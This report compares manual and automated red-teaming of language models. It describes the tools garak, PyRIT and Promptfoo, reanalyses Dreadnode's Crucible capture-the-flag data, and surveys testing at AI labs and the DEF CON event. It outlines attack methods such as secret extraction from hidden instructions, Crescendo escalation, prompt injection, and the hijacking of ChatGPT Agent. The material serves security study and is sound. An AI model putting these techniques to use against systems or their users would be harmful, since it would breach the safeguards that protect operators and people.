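# Why most red-teamers still attack language models by hand

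## What manual and automated testing of language models are

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it, with permission, to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. The term comes from warfare and came to AI through computer security. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text, so an attack on one is usually text too. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as eliciting undesirable behaviour from a model through interaction, typically in a conversation.

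A red-teamer can test a language model manually, by writing each attack and reading each reply, or automatically, by having a program generate, send and score the attacks. In the largest published log of red-teaming, people used programs in about one case in twenty, although those who did succeeded more often. The adoption gap is the difference between how widely people use automated testing and how widely one would expect them to use it given its measured results. How large the gap looks depends a good deal on what counts as automated.

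A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of doing its user's task.

### Who attacks models, and what counts as a find

Companies that build models keep red teams on staff. Microsoft's team described its experience in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Companies also bring in outsiders. OpenAI employed panels of people to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it, according to *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the bank Capital One. Other projects have used crowdworkers to write attacks in bulk. Security consultancies test models and applications for clients. Developers who build products on top of models also test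 them. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is written for a team that has just shipped an internal chatbot and wants to test it right away on hardware it already owns. Competition players attack models in public contests such as the Arena, run by the security company Gray Swan.

People test language models for different reasons. A contest player can stop after one successful attack. A developer may only want to know whether last week's change broke anything, while a company with millions of users needs to estimate how often the model will fail.

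Whichever method they use, testers must decide what a system should do before they can count successful attacks. Derczynski and colleagues call the notion of an AI vulnerability "nebulous" and argue that an attack presupposes a policy, meaning some explicit knowledge of what the application's builder intended. A gory scene is a failure in a homework helper but ordinary output in a tool for crime novelists. Red-teaming also differs from everyday quality testing. According to OpenAI's developer page *Red teaming*, "evals" measure whether a system behaves as intended, while red-teaming probes how it behaves under hostile or unexpected inputs.

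### One test, done twice

For example, an online shop might have a chatbot that answers questions about orders. Its hidden instructions contain a staff discount code and a rule that the chatbot must keep the code secret. The rule is clear, and nobody is harmed if a tester gets the chatbot to reveal the code.

In manual testing, the tester opens the chat window and asks for the code. The chatbot refuses, but the wording of its refusal confirms that a code exists. She asks about its instructions in general and gets a vague summary. She then spends several turns setting up an innocent-looking task in which writing out the code would be a natural step. After her ninth message, the chatbot writes the code with spaces between the letters, and she recognizes it at once. She pastes the conversation into her notes and repeats it in a fresh session, where it fails twice and then works, because a model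 can answer the same input differently each time. The chatbot is her target, and each message she sends hoping to make it fail is an attempt.

A program that does the same job usually has five parts. It needs a connection to the target, normally the interface the shop's own website uses to reach the chatbot. It also needs a source of attempts, which may be a file of old attacks or a second language model that writes new ones. Most programs can also turn one attempt into many by paraphrasing it, translating it or changing its encoding. A judge decides whether each reply is a find, and a log records the attempts, replies and verdicts so that someone can check them later. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security consultancy NVISO, describes the shortest version of this cycle, in which one model writes an attack to suit the application, the target replies, and another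 model grades the reply.

The judge is hard to get right, even for a simple target like a discount code. The simplest judge searches each reply for the exact code, and it would have missed the code the tester found because that code had spaces in it. Purpura and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One is a classifier, a small model trained to recognise a particular kind of harmful text. It needs training examples and struggles with kinds of harm missing from those examples. The other is a general language model that reads the reply and gives a verdict. It would probably catch the spaced-out code, but it can also make mistakes.

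Three open-source tools recur in this field: NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and Promptfoo, from a start-up of the same name. All three have the five parts, but the parts have different names in Microsoft's guide to PyRIT, Promptfoo's *Architecture* and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

| Part | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connection to the target | generator | target | target |
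| Source of attempts | probe | dataset and attack | plugin |
| Alterations | buff | converter | strategy |
| Judge | detector | scorer | grader |
| Log | report and hit log | memory | results report |

The first entry under garak is easy to misread. A "generator" there is the system under attack, since it generates the replies.

Suppose the program starts from 40 attacks in a file, sends each one as written and in two altered forms, and repeats each of those 120 inputs five times, which is garak's default number of replies per prompt, for a total of 600 attempts. If six replies, from three of the inputs, contain the code, the attack success rate is 1% of attempts, 2.5% of distinct inputs, or 100% of challenges, since there was only one secret and the model revealed it. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which one it is.

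### From a saved list to an agent

The least automated program loops through a saved list of attacks that the tester has written or collected, and she may well read the replies herself. To test the shop's chatbot, she could replay her own attempts whenever someone edits its instructions. Purpura and colleagues consider single-message attacks of this sort simple to run but limited against a target that draws on the earlier conversation. They also consider these attacks less effective in general now that developers train models to resist them.

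A scanner comes with its own collection of attacks, called probes. Derczynski and colleagues modelled the scanner garak on Nmap, which sends data to the machines on a network and analyses the replies, and intended it for security teams with little experience of AI systems. The user types a command naming a target, and by default garak runs every active probe and prints a failure rate for each. The user still has to decide which probes are relevant and what the failures mean for the application. A general collection has no test for this particular shop's discount code, so the user would have to write a small probe or detector for it in Python.

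With an attack framework, the tester assembles the test herself. Microsoft compares PyRIT's components to Lego bricks. The tester picks a set of starting prompts, an attack, a stack of converters and a scorer, and she can swap any of them for another. Promptfoo uses a configuration file in much the same way. Its *Red team Configuration* lists the main entries as the target, the plugins, the strategies and the "purpose", a description of the system that guides the writing of the attacks. The shop's rule about the discount code would go in the "purpose" entry. For a developer who doesn't know which plugins to pick, Promptfoo's *Getting started* recommends leaving the setting at "Default", which makes the framework work much like a scanner.

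A program can do all of this without using the target's replies. Some tests instead use an attacker model, a language model that writes an attack, receives the reply and the judge's verdict, and uses them to try again. Purpura and colleagues distinguish methods that keep reworking one message from methods that hold a conversation, such as Crescendo, which begins with harmless questions and escalates. In Promptfoo, the loop ends when it finds a vulnerability or reaches its limit of attempts. Promptfoo (2025) later added a memory that lasts through the whole test, so that a patient's ID number found in one phase could be used in an attack in the next. The person sets the goal, the judge and the limit, and reads the transcripts afterwards. The attacker model does the work that the shop's tester did between messages, when she read a refusal and thought of something else to try.

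Any capable language model can act as the attacker, but developers can also train one for the job. garak includes an attack-generation module whose model was trained on conversations that had led other models to fail. Purpura and colleagues describe systems that train attacker and target against each other to strengthen the target's defences. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses an unreleased in-house attacker, GPT-Red, to harden its own models. Much of the human work now comes before the test, because somebody has to decide which past conversations count as successes worth learning from.

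An agent, a language model that can run programs and work through many steps, can also take over the planning. Promptfoo's *Agent Skills for Evals and Red Teaming* describes a set of instruction files for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The user asks in plain language for a test of an application. If the source code is available, the agent traces how users log in and which tools and data the application can reach, then writes a plan, runs it, sorts the failures and proposes a narrower rerun. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents another such agent, from the security company Dreadnode.

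The request to such an agent can be short, but someone has to think it through. Promptfoo's example request, for testing an assistant that answers questions about invoices, limits the agent to a test account, invoices whose owners are known, and a small number of requests. Testers should check that the test user can open her own invoices before they judge whether the assistant leaks other people's. A refusal in the chat doesn't always show that an attack failed. If the attack aimed to change a stock record, testers have to compare the inventory before and after to find out whether it worked. The agent also needs someone else's permission to attack the shop.

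### The tools in late 2026

In practice, each of the three tools covers several of these degrees. By early December 2026, garak had reached version 0.18.0, with more than 190 probes. NVIDIA describes them as a mix of static, dynamic and adaptive probes, and some now target agents, images and audio, so garak can do much more than replay known attacks. It can test anything from a bare model to a full application with its safeguards in place.

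PyRIT, the standard example of an attack framework, was at version 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists three ways to use it: a command-line scanner, the Python framework, and CoPyRIT, a browser interface in which a person explores a system interactively and reviews the results. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* presents the scanner as the primary way to run an assessment, with ready-made scenarios, one of which is named after garak. PyRIT therefore now works as a scanner for many purposes and also has a manual mode.

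OpenAI, which sells language models, now owns Promptfoo, one of the main tools for attacking them, including its competitors' models. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses run AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to maintain the open-source version and keep supporting other companies' models. They put its following at more than 350,000 developers, 130,000 of them active each month. These figures don't measure the number of red-teamers, since Promptfoo also does ordinary quality testing. Promptfoo's project page now describes it as part of OpenAI and still open source under the same permissive MIT licence. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) lists version 0.125.1, of 25 October, as its latest release. OpenAI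 offers large customers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming, and points developers who want an open-source tool to Promptfoo.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the shop's tester, after her fifth refusal, pastes her message into a different chatbot and asks for a more persuasive version. This is best regarded as manual testing with a writing aid. A program varied the attempt, which is part of automated testing, but she asked for the rewrite, decided whether to use it, sent it and read the reply, so the work still goes at her pace, one message at a time. If she instead has a script send fifty rewrites and show her the ones that worked, the testing is hybrid, because she found a promising approach and a program is trying variations on it. Testing is also hybrid when a program finds something odd and a person pursues it.

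Testing is harder to classify when a person writes every attack by hand but a model scores the replies. Purpura and colleagues sort attacks by who formulates them, which would make this manual. A stricter definition also requires a person to read each reply. The classification depends largely on how the tester uses the scores. If she still reads the replies and treats the score as a second opinion, her work differs little from manual testing. If she writes two hundred attacks, sends them off together and looks only at the ones the model flagged, she is replaying a saved list of her own attacks, without the reading that gives a manual tester ideas for the next one.

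PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, lets testers combine manual and automated work. A person can edit an attack before it is sent and decide the final score, according to the Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. Microsoft's red team describes its practice as "red teaming supported by automation", in contrast to the fully manual probing it did before.

This makes it hard to count manual and automated testing separately. A log on the target's side records only messages and when they arrived. Fifty messages in a few seconds clearly point to a script, but a message rewritten by a chatbot in another browser tab looks the same as one the tester typed. A model that scores replies on the tester's own computer leaves no trace in the log.

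## The Crucible study: who automated and how they fared

The one-in-twenty figure comes from a study that the security company Dreadnode published in April 2025. Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Its researchers analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days on 30 challenges, each with a language model as the target. By Dreadnode's account, automated testing succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual testing 47.6%, yet only 5.2% of users automated their attacks.

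Dreadnode sells automated testing, so it had an interest in finding that automated testing works. SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems* reports that the company raised $14 million to bring two new products to market, and Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming* describes a tool that now has more than 100 attack strategies and an agent that chooses among them. The study's conclusion calls the low uptake of automation an "untapped opportunity". Some of the study's claims hold up well and others don't, but readers can recalculate much of it because Dreadnode published the number of players and the success rates for every challenge.

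Some records of attacks on language models are larger than Crucible's log. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts in one month-long challenge, and NIST, the US standards agency, helped analyse another Gray Swan contest with more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants. Those totals combine attempts that people typed with any that programs sent. Dreadnode tried to separate the two in Crucible's smaller log, so the adoption figure comes from there.

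### How Crucible works

A Crucible challenge is a capture-the-flag puzzle, a format common in security competitions. The player tries to obtain a secret string, called the flag, and submits it to the site as proof. In the whatistheflag series, the flag is in the model's hidden instructions along with an order never to reveal it, like the discount code in the online shop. In the puppeteer series, the player has to make the model produce a particular phrase. The squeeze challenges limit the length of the model's replies so that the flag doesn't fit. In the harder challenges, the model has access to a database (librarian and popcorn), a command line (turtle), or external tools (the brig series).

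The targets were mostly small or ageing models. Many challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and many others ran on Mixtral 8x7B until Dreadnode replaced it with Llama 3.3 in March 2025, so two people who tried the same challenge a few months apart may have attacked different models.

Each challenge comes with a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with runnable Python code, so players don't need to build their own connection to the target. The example in Dreadnode's *Challenge Notebook Architecture* contains a short function that sends the player's text to the target and returns the reply, and a second function that submits the flag. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on Crucible, giving them the same description and starter code that human players receive.

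A player who runs that function by hand, editing the text each time, is still testing manually. If she adds a line or two of Python to loop the function over a list of texts, she has automated the testing. Sending a message through code therefore doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it.

All this makes Crucible an easy place to automate. The connection already exists, the target's owner has invited the attack, and the flag shows whether an attack worked, so a program doesn't need a judge that can recognise harmful text. But a player needs only one success per challenge, so if she gets the flag with her third message, she doesn't need a program.

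### How Dreadnode sorted people from programs

Players didn't declare whether they automated their attacks, so Dreadnode inferred this from the traffic. It sorted sessions, each a run of attempts by one user on one challenge, using fixed rules, a trained classifier and language models acting as judges. Under the rules, very long sessions count as automated and very short ones as manual.

That is sensible for typical cases. According to the study, messages in automated sessions usually arrived at a steady pace, and each varied a little from the last. Manual players paused for irregular lengths of time, presumably to read and think. Mistakes are more likely in unusual sessions. Dreadnode acknowledges that a script that succeeds within seconds or minutes can look like manual work. A patient person who sends several hundred messages over a weekend could also be mistaken for a program.

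Dreadnode's example of automation is a session of 614 attempts on popcorn, where a chatbot guards a hidden table in a database. The attempts were variations on database queries, and the last one worked because it contained a near miss for the table's name and some reassuring words. Dreadnode attributes this persistence to a program, arguing that a person would have given up after dozens of failures. That may well be right, but the few messages Dreadnode published could also have come from a stubborn person who kept editing the same query.

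The sorting method also makes one finding partly circular. Dreadnode reports that automated sessions involved far more attempts than manual ones, but a session's length helped decide its label, so some difference was bound to appear.

### What the 5.2% counts

Dreadnode describes the 5.2% as a share of users in one place and as a share of attacks in another. In its advice to security teams, it writes that 3–5% of users automated. The 5.2% is probably a share of user–challenge pairs, where a pair is one person's whole effort on one challenge.

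Users tried 3.96 challenges each on average, so 1,674 users make about 6,629 user-challenge pairs. Dreadnode labelled 347 of these pairs as automated, or 5.2%. The study doesn't set out this calculation, but its table of challenges supports it. The table's player counts add up to 6,627, and multiplying each count by that challenge's rate of automation gives about 345 automated pairs. Among sessions, the automated share was 4.38%.

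These figures only put limits on the share of users who ever automated. At least 37 of the 492 players on the bear4 challenge did, so the share of all users is at least about 2%. It could be as high as 21% if every automated user-challenge pair belonged to a different person. It would be 5.2% if people who automated did so on every challenge they tried and tried as many as everyone else. But a player might solve three easy puzzles by hand and write a script for the fourth. If most of the people who automated worked like that, the share of users who sometimes automate would be several times 5.2%.

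Most of the attempts, however, were automated. The study reports averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but these can't be averages per session. The ten most active countries account for 8,356 sessions. If 4.38% of those were automated, the two averages would give about 237,000 attempts, more than the entire log contains. Taken per pair, they give about 214,200, almost exactly the real total. On that reading, the automated pairs produced about 164,000 attempts, roughly three quarters of the total.

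The table below combines the study's figures with totals calculated from them.

| | Manual | Automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User–challenge pairs | about 6,280 | 347 |
| Average attempts per pair | 8.0 | 472.5 |
| Total attempts | about 50,000 | about 164,000 |
| Share of pairs that ended in a solve | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Total solves | about 2,990 | about 240 |
| Attempts per solve | about 17 | about 680 |

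Few players automated their attacks, but automated attacks made up most of the traffic. The 5.2% figure is a share of players, so it doesn't show that attacks on language models are mostly manual.

### Success, challenge by challenge

The success rates are also shares of pairs. Applying 69.5% to the automated pairs and 47.6% to the manual pairs gives about 3,230 solves, and the solves in the table of challenges add up to 3,233.

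Dreadnode divides automated work into two groups. People who used only programs succeeded 76.9% of the time, and those who combined programs with manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time. For these rates to average 69.5%, slightly more than half of the automated pairs must have been hybrid. Dreadnode still suggests that hybrid testing may be the best approach. The lower hybrid success rate doesn't refute this, because a player who tries by hand, gets stuck and then writes a script ends up in the hybrid group on the challenges she found hard.

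The automated group did better on 25 of the 30 challenges. The table shows a selection to illustrate the range. Its last column is an estimate based on the number of players and the rounded automation rate.

| Challenge | Players | Manual success | Automated success | Automated pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| extractor | 831 | 33% | 27% | about 15 |
| bear4 | 492 | 84% | 95% | about 39 |
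| whatistheflag | 394 | 71% | 100% | about 20 |
| puppeteer4 | 242 | 60% | 77% | about 26 |
| turtle | 87 | 8% | 75% | about 4 |
| librarian | 82 | 41% | 25% | about 4 |
| deeptweak | 33 | 0% | 56% | about 16 |
| popcorn | 26 | 0% | 50% | about 22 |

Most of the individual results come from very few people. The 75% on turtle is probably three out of four players, and the 25% on librarian one out of four. Dreadnode warns that some of its samples are too small for firm conclusions about single challenges.

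People who automated had a success rate 22 percentage points higher than manual players, and easier challenges don't explain the difference. Weighting the manual success rate on each challenge in the table by the number of automated pairs there (about 39 for bear4, about four for turtle) gives the rate manual players would have had on the automated users' mix of challenges. That rate is about 48%, almost the same as the 47.6% they actually achieved.

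Dreadnode warns that people automate more on difficult challenges, which could exaggerate the benefit of automation there. Automation was very common on popcorn (85% of players) and deeptweak (48%), where manual players never succeeded. But it was also more common than average on bear4, which most people solved by hand. Across the whole log, the automated users' challenges were about as hard as everyone else's.

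Popcorn and deeptweak widen the gap somewhat. Only about 21 people tried them manually, but the two challenges account for more than a tenth of the automated pairs. Without them, the reweighted manual rate rises to about 54% and the automated rate to about 71%, leaving a gap of about 17 points.

Dreadnode also compared manual and automated versions of the same kind of attack. For example, a person can disguise a request as something innocent, or a program can generate many such disguises. Even for techniques usually associated with human creativity, automation had an advantage of 37.1 percentage points. This suggests that the programs did more than try every possible password, but the people who automated those techniques may have differed from those who didn't.

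### Persistence as an explanation

An average manual attempt was about 40 times as likely to succeed as an automated one. Manual players captured about one flag for every 17 attempts, and automated users captured about one for every 680. The automated users still did better overall because they made about 60 times as many attempts per challenge.

In one manual session, a player on whatistheflag proposed a guessing game in which the model would make up a riddle and write out only the answer, and the player would guess the riddle. The model gave away the flag on the twelfth attempt. The player based each message on what they had learned from earlier replies, and Dreadnode argues that automated systems would struggle to find such an approach. The popcorn session needed about 50 times as many attempts, each less thoughtful. If a program sent them, nobody had to think about most of them, but someone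 had to write the program. Whether that saved time depends on how long the manual route would have taken.

The average of eight manual attempts is very low. It includes people who solved a puzzle at once and people who typed a message or two, lost interest and left. Those who left count as manual failures, so the manual success rate reflects what people achieved with whatever effort they made, which was often very little.

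A difference in persistence could account for a large part of the gap, even if programs had no better ideas than people. Suppose every manual attempt had the same 6% chance of success, independently of the others. A player who made 20 attempts would then succeed about 70% of the time, matching the automated users. The real number of attempts would have to be higher, because easy challenges supply many of the quick solves and someone on her fifteenth attempt is probably stuck on a hard one. This rough calculation can't establish how persistent a manual player would have to be.

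If so, automation still has a real advantage, because a program makes persistence cheap. It just isn't evidence that programs attack more cleverly.

### What the study cannot separate

Players chose their own methods. Those who wrote scripts could program, and they probably had more experience of security work than those who didn't. A researcher at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, entered a red-teaming competition in which participants could use either Crucible's web page or Inspect, a framework from Britain's AI safety institute. The researcher wrote that Crucible was the easiest way to take part, but that Inspect's automatic testing was "a huge boost to anyone who braved learning how to use it". People willing to learn a new framework for a contest might also have beaten the average player by hand.

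Users who automate are also likely to care more about winning. Writing even a short script takes effort, and people tend to do it after they've decided to finish a challenge. Casual visitors rarely get that far, so nearly all of their failures count against manual testing.

The sorting rules may add to this effect. On the popcorn challenge, half of the roughly 22 players who count as automated succeeded, and none of the four who count as manual did. The challenge may require a program, or it may just require hundreds of attempts. Anyone who made that many attempts was put in the automated group, whether or not they used a program. If attempts are what matter, the sorting would explain why no manual player succeeded.

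Other biases narrow the gap. A skilled player who solves a challenge in two minutes has no reason to automate, so the quickest successes raise the manual rate. A script that succeeds almost immediately may also count as manual. The study's figures aren't enough to calculate the net effect, but the published gap probably overstates what the average manual player would gain by automating. The manual group contains nearly everyone who barely tried, which is a large bias when the average manual effort was eight messages.

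The 347 automated pairs also come from an unknown number of people. If 40 skilled programmers automated on eight or nine challenges each, the result would reflect their skill more than the effect of automation. It would be fairer to compare the same people's results on challenges of similar difficulty, some attacked by hand and some with a program. Better still, an organiser could assign the method at random and give everyone the same amount of time.

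### How long a solve took

Dreadnode reports that manual solves were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 minutes for automated ones. It calls this a factor of 5.2, but 11.6 divided by 1.5 is 7.7, and rounding can't account for the difference. The factor may come from other medians, or it may be a mistake, since 5.2 is also the adoption percentage.

The average times are quite different from the medians. On bear4, a manual solve took 30.9 hours on average and an automated one 430.8 hours. On brig1, the automated average is 7,512.7 hours, or 313 days, and it seems to come from a single solve. Since nobody works on a puzzle for 313 days without a break, these averages almost certainly measure calendar time, including time the player spent on other things. A player who failed in October and returned in January with a script would have an extremely slow automated solve, even if the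 script needed only ten minutes.

Several of the times also conflict with one another:

- On whatistheflag4, the text has manual players ahead, at 3.9 minutes against 25.8. In the table of averages, automated solves took 0.6 hours and manual ones 321.4.
- On popcorn, the text gives 167 minutes for manual solves, but according to the table no manual player solved it.
- Dreadnode concludes that automation is faster on challenges that call for systematic exploration. Its own medians give manual players a 13-minute advantage on those challenges.

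The first conflict may reflect a few players who took very long breaks, but the other two are harder to explain. The times do support Dreadnode's modest conclusion that when a challenge has a quick solution, people tend to find it by hand before anyone thinks of writing a program.

Dreadnode's later work measures time in the same way. Dawson and colleagues report that AI agents solved hard Crucible challenges more than 5,000 times as efficiently as people. On the challenge called turtle, human players took 1,296.5 hours on average, while two of the agents took 8.9 and 18.4 minutes. The human average probably includes weeks when players weren't working on the challenge. The agents' times leave out failed runs, and each of those two agents solved turtle in only one run out of ten. Agents may well be much faster than people at these puzzles, but this comparison can't show by how much.

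### Players and professionals

Dawson and colleagues call Crucible's human players "human security researchers". Some certainly are, but the site is also a place to learn. Dreadnode advises newcomers to start with the Bear series and then try the Puppeteer and What is the Flag? series. Challenges from those three series make up 49% of the pairs in the study.

A public contest probably supplied many of the players. The log has 598 users from Singapore, more than from any other country, and 559 from the United States. In October 2024, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, held a competition with Dreadnode as its vendor. According to GovTech's *Singapore AI CTF (26 Oct 2024)* (2024), the competition was open to all and had a separate category for pre-university students, teams of up to four and a top prize of 10,000 Singapore dollars. More than 1,600 people took part, according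 to SICW's *SG AI CTF* (2025). Dreadnode acknowledges that particular events affected regional participation and that its users may not represent security researchers worldwide.

Contest players may work differently from people who practise on their own. About 13% of the sessions from Singapore ended in a solve, compared with 25% of those from the United States. A larger share of beginners or the 48-hour limit on the contest's first round could explain the difference. The log may also misrepresent teams. If one member of a four-person team wrote a script and the other three typed messages, it could show one automated user and three manual ones, although all four belonged to a team that automated.

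Dreadnode added ready-made attacks on language models to its commercial platform in September 2025, five months after the study appeared (Dreadnode, 2025). The players in the log could already have used other tools, such as PyRIT, but the notebooks provided only a way to send one message at a time. Dreadnode also made some challenges harder in May 2025 because models had improved. A similar study today could find a very different share of automation.

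Some differences between professional work and these puzzles favor automation, and others favor manual testing. A company that wants failure rates and repeat tests benefits more from automation than a player who needs one flag. But a consultant testing a bank's chatbot may have no starter code and no permission to send thousands of messages. A successful attack also doesn't produce a flag, so she has to decide whether a slightly too helpful answer about someone's mortgage counts as a failure.

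## How much automation is used in laboratories, companies and public events

Crucible's 5.2% figure covers players on one website before April 2025. For other testers, OpenAI reports hours of computing, contest organisers report attempts, and a recent literature review counts exercises and papers. None of these three measures gives the share of people who automate.

### OpenAI from 2022 to 2026

Most of OpenAI's testing was manual in early 2022, when outside experts tested its image generator DALL·E 2, according to the company's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). By November 2024, OpenAI also used automated testing and a mix of manual and automated methods. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, call a test automated when an AI model or a template generates the attacks, even if people grade the replies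 by hand.

OpenAI combined manual and automated testing for DALL·E 3, a later image generator. People explored the system freely and found weak spots, such as images that could spread misinformation. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. DALL·E 3 relies on a language model to pass requests to the image generator, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused or adequately rewritten the bad requests. This let OpenAI repeat the test on later versions quickly and cheaply. Nearly all the attempts in such a test are automated, although they are based on people's ideas.

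People also noticed problems nobody had planned to look for. While testing the speech features of GPT-4o, red-teamers found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A judge built to detect harmful text would probably have missed this.

In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI warned that campaigns with outside experts take so much time and money that smaller organisations may not be able to run them at scale. OpenAI also acknowledged that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or invent new attacks that didn't work.

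According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company has used automated attackers to train each production model since GPT-5.3. GPT-Red, the strongest of them, learned by playing against a group of defending models. It earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task.

OpenAI still describes human red-teaming as critical, but it argues that people can't write attacks in the volume and variety that training requires. Much of GPT-Red's output therefore adds to what human testers supplied, so the growth of automated attacks at OpenAI doesn't mean that programs have taken over an equal amount of human work.

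### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes automation at almost every stage of the search for jailbreaks. Attacker models wrote the fixed set of prompts for the basic test, and half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Other attackers conversed with Astra and adapted their approach to its answers. To test the model together with its safeguards, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, varied them systematically, and ran automated searches for new kinds.

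One measured part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 23 years of nonstop use of a single chip. If each attempt took ten minutes of chip time, which is only a guess, this would cover 1.2 million attempts. A person sending one message a minute for eight hours a day would need 2,500 working days to match it. Long tasks in which the model uses tools take more computing per attempt, so the real number of attempts may be much lower, but a human team probably still couldn't come close.

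OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for the earlier GPT-5.6. The figure for Astra is lower, but OpenAI did not necessarily automate less, because the figure covers only part of the effort and excludes the computing that the attacker models used. OpenAI also considers its newer attackers more efficient, meaning they do more testing per hour of computing.

OpenAI still used people in several parts of Astra's testing. It took some of its hardest test requests from human red-teaming. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples used to test its misuse monitor, the system that watches conversations for dangerous requests. Four private red-teaming companies also looked for jailbreaks, combining human expertise with automated methods. Their interface showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary users can't see.

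Outside testers also examined the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, describes a weakness in an early variant. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused requests when SecureBio tested whether it would help evade biosecurity screening. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

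SecureBio found this weakness with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers can give to one model after another. Running such a test takes little human effort, but people had to design this one and recognise that the new model was behaving differently from its predecessors.

### Other laboratories and government testers

Anthropic also divides the work between people and programs. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026, it assessed biological risks through expert red-teaming, automated evaluations and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, it used an automated assessment to look for deception and other misaligned behaviour. It had its own staff and outsiders attack the cybersecurity safeguards that restrict Claude Fable 5, the public version of that model.

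These tests had different purposes. An expert judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is measuring what the model can do, and may never need a jailbreak. Anthropic's use of biologists therefore shows that it relies on human judgement for some dangerous subjects, but is weak evidence of how Anthropic's testers write their attacks.

Microsoft's red team moved from fully manual probing to human-led red-teaming supported by tools. This account covers only one team and doesn't give the share of attempts or hours that is automated.

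OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. Starting in May 2025, the institute used manual testing and automated attacks to find several universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on various weaknesses. OpenAI's other testing of these safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, but the company doesn't break those hours down by method.

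In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Its experts found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit, then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent through text it read. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, which is an unusual form of hybrid testing.

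Apart from SecureBio's report, these accounts come from the laboratories themselves. A company that has just released a powerful model has good reason to publicise a large testing effort, and a high total of computing hours sounds impressive. The accounts are still good evidence that automation is in regular use, because OpenAI describes in some detail what its programs did and reports jailbreaks that its searches found. They are weaker evidence about how OpenAI's red-teamers spend their time.

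### Public events

In August 2024 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted Generative Red Team 2, a public exercise meant to resemble a professional evaluation. At the previous year's event, participants had looked for single prompts that made several models misbehave. This time participants tested one model against its model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave. Any behaviour that significantly violated the card counted as a flaw. CSET (2024) reported that participants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

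This rule made purely manual work tedious. Suppose a participant sends the same input 20 times and gets six bad replies. The observed failure rate is 30%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. With 60 bad replies in 200 tries, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%. Few people would want to paste the same message into a chat window 200 times, but a Python loop can do it easily.

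According to CSET, all participants used Inspect, the British testing framework, but CSET's own researcher, who won the contest, wrote that they could also use Crucible's web page. The winner's first-hand account is more convincing, so some participants may not have automated their attacks. The event still shows that organisers can push people towards automation by asking for a failure rate instead of one striking example.

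The participants still had to decide what to look for, which a framework couldn't do for them. A team of judges worked all weekend, assessing every report by hand. CSET concluded that frameworks help with the repetitive parts of testing, but that deciding what counts as a harm often remains subjective. CSET based its view of wider practice on talks and conversations at one conference, where people may discuss unusual projects more than routine work.

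By this report's definitions, an entrant who wrote an input and used Inspect to repeat it was doing something between manual and hybrid testing, because repeating the input added attempts but no new ideas. The event would therefore look highly automated if measured by the number of attempts, but manual if measured by how many people thought of the attacks.

It is also unclear how many attacks in other contests were automated. Participants in the Gray Swan contest that NIST helped analyse made roughly 600 attempts each on average. Persistent people could have typed that many over several weeks, or a few participants with scripts could have produced most of the total. Many contests reward only successful attacks, regardless of how they were produced.

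### Published research

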